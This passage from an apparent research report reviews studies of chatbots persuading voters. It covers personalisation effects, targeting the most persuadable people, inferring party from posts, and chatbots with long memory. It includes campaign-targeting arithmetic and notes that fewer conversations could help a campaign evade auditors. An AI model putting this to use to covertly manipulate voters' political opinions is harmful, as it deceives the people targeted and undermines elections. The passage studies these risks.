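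On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than 1 point. The benefit was small, about a fifth of what the researchers gained by telling models to supply facts. One likely reason is that models without profiles could still read what people wrote during the conversation. If someone says they can't afford their rent, for example, the chatbot can choose an argument about housing that fits their situation.

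In Poland, Lin and colleagues instructed some of their chatbots not to adapt to the voter's concerns, views or background. The usual chatbots were given the voter's preferred candidate, their likelihood of voting, and the issue that mattered most to them and why. Without personalisation, the gap between voters who heard opposing chatbots fell from 9.9 points to about 8.4. This change could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 2.9. The experiment therefore can't rule out that personalisation supplied more than half of the effect.

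In Poland, the usual chatbot raised the stated chance of voting by 4.4 points among supporters of the liberal candidate, and this effect disappeared without personalisation. Among supporters of the right-wing candidate, the estimate went in the opposite direction. I see no clear reason why personalisation would help one side's chatbot and hurt the other's, so I would put this down to chance.

The differences between these studies explain most of the disagreement about personalisation.

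| Study | What the AI knew | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Political ideology | A message for the other side | Ratings and willingness to donate | Clear advantage |
| Salvi and colleagues | Basic personal details | Human debaters | Agreement after a debate | Clear advantage |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic details | A generic AI message | Opinion on policy | No clear advantage |
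| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine further details | AI without the profile | Opinion on policy | 0.43 points |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Voting plans, main issue and reasons | AI told not to personalise | Preferred candidate | No clear advantage |

The last three rows better indicate what a propagandist would gain from a profile, because a propagandist without one can still send a good generic message.

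### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A chatbot could also adapt to how a person reacts during the conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. Each person had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

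With the measurements, people moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved towards it in 25 of 47 conversations, compared with 12 of 46 without the measurements. If this held up, the benefit would be much larger than any found from a written profile.

There are good reasons to doubt that it will. The sample was tiny, and the researchers gave the model either both the measurements and the instructions or neither. The model also asked fewer questions when it had both, so people may have been responding to a more assertive style. Wei and colleagues don't claim that the model recognised anyone's emotions. A better test would give the model the same instructions every time but sometimes give it another person's heartbeat data.

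The experiment also shows why ratings of persuasiveness are a poor substitute for measuring opinions. In the second half of the session, after the researchers told people about the sensing, they rated the chatbot much less persuasive, but their opinions moved about as much as before. One participant said the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but had changed nothing.

### Choosing whom to target

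Suppose that a chatbot moves people by 10 points on average, and that its true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 4. A campaign can talk to only a fifth of them. It scores everyone's profile, and the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. If scores and effects both follow a normal distribution, the people in the top fifth score 1.4 standard deviations above average. Choosing them adds

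$$0.3 \times 4 \times 1.4 = 1.7 \text{ points}$$

| Correlation between score and true effect | Extra effect | Average effect on the chosen fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 points | 10.6 points |
| 0.3 | 1.7 points | 11.7 points |
| 0.6 | 3.4 points | 13.4 points |
| 1.0 | 5.6 points | 15.6 points |

At a correlation of 0.3, the campaign gets 17% more persuasion from the same number of conversations. About a third of the people it chooses will still be less susceptible than average. If the true effects vary half as much, every figure in the second column halves.

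A chatbot can talk to a million people as easily as to 200,000, and talking to all of them would change far more opinions in total than talking only to the most persuadable fifth. Targeting that fifth helps when something other than the chatbot's capacity is limited, such as people's willingness to discuss politics. It might also help a campaign stay hidden, since fewer conversations leave less evidence for auditors to find.

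A campaign may not need a subtle score, because the most useful thing to know about a person is probably whether they already agree. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, compared with 9.4 among all participants, probably in part because of ceiling effects. But someone who moves from 15 to 30 on a 100-point scale still opposes the policy, so a campaign that wants votes would do better to look for people close to changing sides, even if their opinions move less.

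### Guessing politics from ordinary writing

Models can often infer a person's party from their online posts. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on posts by about 5,500 Americans. Some had declared their party on Debate.org. The others were Reddit users whose comments had been well received in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The researchers excluded posts from those two forums and asked the models to guess each person's party from the remaining posts.

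They scored the guesses using F1, which penalises both missed and mistaken labels. Random guessing would score 0.5 here, and a perfect model 1. From posts on non-political subjects, GPT-4o scored 0.80 for Reddit users and 0.69 for Debate.org users. With equal numbers from each party, 0.80 means it classified roughly four in five people correctly. Posts about politics raised the Reddit score only to 0.83.

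Guesses from a single text were much worse, scoring about 0.61 for non-political Reddit posts. GPT-4o did better by guessing from many texts and keeping the guesses it was most confident about. Texts about religion, economics and health revealed much more than texts about sport and fashion. Some useful clues were cultural, such as mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift.

These people were unusually easy to classify, because all of them had announced a party or taken part in a partisan forum. The models also had only two answers to choose from, although many voters support neither party. Lee and colleagues didn't test conversations with chatbots. People may tell a chatbot more about their health, work and family than they post in public, which could make guessing their party easier.

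### Why susceptibility is harder to predict

A model can learn to recognise Republicans because millions of people have said online that they are Republicans, and their tastes and vocabulary overlap. Nobody can label people by their susceptibility to persuasion in the same way, because nobody can observe what someone who received a message would have thought without it.

Measuring opinions before and after a message doesn't solve the problem, because people's answers also vary for other reasons. Suppose that true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the targeting example, and that answers drift between surveys with a standard deviation of 15. The correlation between the change a researcher sees and the true effect is then

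$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4^2 + 15^2}} = 0.26$$

Even a profile that predicted true effects perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.26 with the observed changes. This makes good predictors hard to find, and means the weak links in personality studies may understate the real ones. By these figures, an observed correlation of 0.1 would correspond to a true one of about 0.4.

How easily a person can be persuaded may also be less stable than what they believe. A voter who supports one party in March will probably still support it in June, but the same voter might be easy to persuade on housing and impossible to persuade on abortion, or might accept an argument from a neutral chatbot and reject it from a partisan one. A person's party has been a poor guide to how far their views move.

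### What mass conversation data could add

A company that runs a popular chatbot could avoid some of these problems. It could randomly vary what the chatbot says to millions of users, then use their later conversations to estimate how their views had changed. The estimates for individuals would be noisy, but averaging over enough users would largely remove the noise, and the company could learn which kinds of people respond to which arguments.

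In the nearest published attempt, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to pick replies using more than 56,000 persuasive conversations, and adding people's profiles increased persuasion by less than a point. A large chatbot company has vastly more data, so this result doesn't settle what it could achieve. But if most people respond best to the same facts, more data will mainly help the company find more persuasive facts, rather than tailor them to each person.

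Small gains can still matter when they cost almost nothing. Suppose that a company's chatbot tries to persuade 5 million voters, and that each point gained on the opinion scale wins 1% of their votes. Personalisation that adds 0.43 points would then win about 21,500 extra votes, enough to decide a very close election if the effect lasted until polling day. The same conversations would win 425,000 votes without personalisation, so reaching those voters would matter about twenty times as much as knowing their profiles.

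Wrong guesses about people's profiles would reduce the gain from personalisation. If a model guesses people's politics correctly four times in five, personalisation helps only when a wrong guess reduces persuasion by less than four times what a right guess adds. The poor results for wrongly tailored donation appeals suggest that this reduction can be substantial.

A government may find the same data more useful for coercion, because it only needs to know what people believe to find its opponents. But false alarms would be as much of a problem as with other surveillance. If 5% of the population opposed the government and a model correctly classified 80% of opponents and 80% of everyone else, only about one in six of the people it flagged would be an opponent.

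The biggest gap in the evidence is on chatbots that keep information about a user for months or years. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found just one study that explicitly used personalisation, and most of the studies it reviewed tested a single encounter. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) proposes that AI will change opinions more when it uses a broader profile than when it uses only a person's last answer, but presents this as a hypothesis based on a simulation.

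A chatbot's long memory could help it persuade people in ways that a questionnaire can't. The chatbot might learn which arguments a person accepted before, or raise a subject just after the person has lost a job. People might also trust a chatbot more because it remembers their children's names, even if it never uses that information in an argument. To test this, researchers could recruit people who have used a chatbot for a year, give all the chatbots the same persuasive goal, and randomly choose which ones can consult the user's history. They would need to measure opinions weeks later, since most of a conversation's immediate effect fades.
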